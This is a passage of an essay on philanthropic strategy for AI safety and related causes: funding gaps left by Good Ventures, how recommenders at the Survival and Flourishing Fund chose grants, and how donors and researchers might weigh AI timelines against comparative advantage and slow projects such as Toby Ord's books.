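The fund left out amounts that were both under $100,000 and under a tenth of the organisation's request, so some of the zeros may actually be small amounts.

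Todd warned that the list wasn't very reliable, because the recommenders had put less thought into grants beyond the real budget. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, got $250,000 in the round, and Todd would have been happy to see it get $1 million. But the simulation shows no published increase for SecureBio until the budget grows by more than $5 million, so a donor using the list to find gaps would have funded other organizations first.

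### How one recommender looked for gaps

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was also a recommender. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi (2024) describes judging well over 100 applications, with about $1 million depending on the result. He read most applications once and looked selectively at the accompanying documents.

Zvi moved groups up if they would have trouble raising money elsewhere. He moved METR, the evaluation organisation, down because even funders outside the usual circle knew it did great work, and its budget was outgrowing the fund's. He also marked down programmes that recruit and train people, partly because he thought other people were likely to favour them. The simulated grant to MATS, a research training programme, suggests that he was right about that.

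The guess about METR was riskier. Todd listed METR as worth considering because it hadn't received Open Philanthropy money recently and its computing costs were rising fast. If enough donors assume a well-known group will find money elsewhere, that group has the waiting problem 80,000 Hours describes.

Zvi put less emphasis than in 2021 on research that would take a long time to produce results, but didn't drop it, because AI might come later and the next dollar spent there still seemed very valuable. Zvi judged this marginal value without estimating how the field divides its money between short and long timelines.

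### Why Kaufman accepts these gaps

Kaufman objects to gap-filling in general but accepts it for work that Good Ventures stopped funding, because Good Ventures wanted to face fewer disputes and hadn't judged the work less deserving. A donor who takes over the funding isn't overriding Good Ventures' judgment, so Good Ventures has no reason to shift its other grants to offset hers.

The foundation's announcement supports this reading. The foundation said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work" and that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin. It hoped other donors would take on some of the opportunities.

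Moskovitz's comments under Berger's post complicate Berger's account. Moskovitz wrote that the cuts fell on areas where conviction was low and the potential for pain was greatest. Moskovitz had thought for a long time about whether insect welfare was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and hadn't been convinced, which is partly a judgment about merit. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism for not believing in the work.

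Kaufman's reason fits some of the areas better than others. A more general reason is that Good Ventures wanted others to replace it. Moskovitz hoped that somebody who felt strongly about insect welfare would "take the wheel". Filling a gap that the funder wants filled doesn't start a contest over influence, even if the funder had doubts about the work.

Work that a funder has dropped may still harm other people. Moskovitz thought some of the work had downsides for the wider movement, including its reputation, and that having a different funder would reduce them. One commenter doubted this, since other funders might be less careful about the movement's reputation than Good Ventures was. Moskovitz replied that spreading the work across funders reduces some of the risks, some of the time. A donor considering an area that a funder left for this reason should ask whether the project would cause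 the same problems under a new funder.

### What has happened to them since

Funding for digital minds seems to have recovered best. A few months after the announcement, someone at Rethink Priorities described its losses under the heading *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. The Navigation Fund had agreed to support the organisation's insect welfare work through 2026. Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement money for its digital minds work, but had no long-term commitments for it.

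In October 2025, about sixteen months after the withdrawal, an update on Berger's post reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some big-picture research about the future, case by case. Longview Philanthropy asked for proposals on digital minds in 2025 and again in 2026, when *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* offered project grants and fellowships. Manifund's bulletin also lists AI welfare among the interests of Macroscopic, a Swiss funder.

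The update didn't mention high-school outreach or the rationality community. Lightcone had started losing funding earlier. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and exploratory projects. Lightcone Infrastructure sought $2 million from the public in *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), which shows $1,457,155 raised (73%). Lightcone was also one of the ten largest recommendations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Other donors have covered much of this gap, but they have to do so every year.

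Todd expected the most pressing gaps to be better covered within a couple of years, and thought this could make early gifts especially valuable. At least one reader replied that the advice had convinced them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares so they could donate quickly.

The prediction has been fairly accurate. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million across all its causes. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2026 rounds, it expected to distribute $20–40 million. The field's total funding has roughly tripled in a year.

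These records only track money, though. Nobody seems to have checked whether grants in the abandoned areas did 1.5 to 3 times as much good as grants elsewhere, so the main evidence that filling these gaps was a good use of money is still Todd's estimate, made before most of the money arrived.

### Gaps that more money doesn't close

Some gaps come from the way large funders work. Todd pointed out that Open Philanthropy could easily miss individuals, urgent requests and new organisations that needed less than $250,000. Small donors could act as "angel donors", backing a new group first and passing it on to Open Philanthropy if it did well.

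The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialises in grants of this kind, made a similar case for itself while raising money in late 2024. It argued that somebody had to fund researchers outside the big institutions, people changing careers and odd projects that might turn out very good. It put the minimum useful scale at well over $1 million a year, since $1 million pays for only about ten years of one person's work.

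The fund had already changed its grants in response to other groups' work. BlueDot Impact and MATS were training more newcomers, so the fund planned to support fewer people at the very start of their careers and more who had finished some training or were changing direction mid-career. More than two-thirds of a typical MATS cohort applied to the fund for money. One reader asked why it didn't go further and leave early-career grants to Open Philanthropy.

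The fund's argument shows that these jobs need a funder, but not that its grants beat the alternatives, as the fund admitted. It did have one good piece of evidence that the gap was real: in January 2022 there were serious talks about closing the fund and letting others take over its main functions, but nearly three years later, many of the proposed replacements still didn't exist.

A 2026 post called for "unhobbled donors", people who will give quickly and take risks that large funders avoid. Some of its examples are gaps that large funders couldn't fill even with more money. METR can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation without damaging its own independence. American law limits what each person can give directly to a political campaign (the post puts the limit at $7,000), so having many donors matters more to a campaign than having rich ones. Groups that lobby without limits can't offer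 donors a tax deduction, so they find it harder to raise money.

The writer works on AI safety communications, policy and field-building, so has a stake in some of the work the post calls neglected. The writer was also less sure about what existing funders were doing than about the post's main claim, that donors should give early.

Short timelines appear in the post only as a reason to give soon. Neither Todd nor the Long-Term Future Fund compared funding for short timelines with funding for long ones either. They found gaps by asking which funder had left an area, or what kind of grant large funders couldn't make.

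Measuring the field's split between quick and slow work would probably have missed most of these gaps. Good Ventures cut less than a tenth of any programme, and the cuts included both kinds of work: conservative think tanks, which are most useful while a Republican administration is in office, and work with high-school students, who need years before they can contribute. The overall split would hardly have changed, even though some organisations lost their largest source of money. A small donor can find gaps like these by talking to grantees and funders, without estimating the split.

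### Moving people instead of money

A donor can switch from funding short-timeline work one year to long-timeline work the next, but a researcher who makes the same switch may have to give up years of training. For people deciding what to work on, 80,000 Hours therefore adds comparative advantage, or what you do best relative to others in the community, to the portfolio approach.

80,000 Hours gives an example in which you are choosing between software engineering, where you would donate much of your salary, and an operations job at a nonprofit. You are good at engineering and average at operations. Somebody else in the community could take the same operations job or go into finance, where they would earn and donate more than you could. 80,000 Hours concludes that you should take the operations job so that the other person can go into finance.

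This can be right even if the other person is better at operations than you are. Suppose the yearly value of each option is as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Operations job | Earning to donate |
|---|---|---|
| You | $80,000 | $90,000 as an engineer |
| The other person | $100,000 | $150,000 in finance |

If you become an engineer and the other person takes the operations job, the total is $190,000. If you swap, it is $230,000, because you do slightly less good but the other person does much more.

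The gain depends on the other person going into finance. If your choice wouldn't change their plans, you would give up your better option for nothing. 80,000 Hours accepts that people in a real community only partly adjust their plans to each other's, and is unsure how much weight to give comparative advantage. It suggests using surveys to find out which skills are common and which are in demand, but warns that the future supply of skills is what matters.

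The same reasoning limits when a researcher should switch timelines to fill a gap. In the invented field, long-timeline work is worth twice as much at the margin, so a donor choosing between equally good projects should fund the long-timeline one. A researcher should switch only if she would keep more than half of her productivity. If retraining takes three of her next ten years and leaves her 70% as productive as she is now, she would do 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% as much work over the decade, so staying is very slightly better. A student who hasn't chosen a specialism gives up much less by going where the gap is.

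80,000 Hours also thinks people should specialise more than they would on their own. If everyone stays flexible to fill gaps as they appear, the community ends up with plenty of generalists and too few experts. It suggests being willing to spend several more years learning a specialist skill. Those years are riskier for someone who expects transformative AI by 2030, and the article doesn't adjust its advice for timelines.

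### Whether Ord should write another book

Before writing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, Ord worried that advanced AI might arrive too soon for the book to matter. There turned out to be time, and people working on the biggest risks now tell Ord that the book inspired them. After writing it, Ord thought it was too late to write another.

In the essay for Forethought, Ord concludes that this argument was weaker than it had seemed. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, release it and reach people. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were certainly enough time.

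On that reasoning alone, a book is the better choice if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project (1 ÷ 0.8). Ord adds that AI safety work may be worth more now than later, because fewer people are doing it now, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. If being early doubled the value of the quick project, the book would have to do more than 2.5 times as much good.

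The answer also depends on whose forecast you use. Ord reports a distribution for Kokotajlo with a median of 2030, so a book started in 2026 would be more likely than not to come too late. It would then need to be more than twice as good as the quick project, even before counting the extra value of working now.

Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. His reason is that a person's best option is often several times better than the next. Wiblin goes further in his summary of the August 2026 interview, saying that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this matters little if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives.

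That is true, but the conclusion depends mostly on the large multiple. Ord's examples are *The Precipice*, the field of AI governance and Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009 and which has grown to more than 10,000 members. All three had enough time and succeeded. Someone choosing a slow project today can't count on enough time or success, and may overestimate the project's value by more than the discount for timelines corrects for.

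In the interview, Ord agrees that short-timeline work has special advantages. It is more concrete, fewer people do it, and it prepares for the period when society is least ready. But Ord objects to telling everyone to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two, because international treaties, alternatives to current alignment methods, and institutions for a world with little work left for humans all take longer. Ord also thinks people avoid slow projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived first, but feeling foolish wouldn't be evidence that the choice was wrong.

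Ord would rather have people specialise in different dates than have each of them hedge. Small donors and researchers should therefore usually commit to one side. A small donor's gift is too small to use up the best opportunities there, and a researcher's expertise takes years to build.

If people choose only by their own opportunities, though, the field may end up unbalanced. Most people who already have jobs in AI safety may be best placed to work on the next few years, as Forethought argues, and each could be right to stay. Students who haven't specialised and funders would then have to correct most of the imbalance. Funders can pay for the training and salaries of people preparing for later dates.
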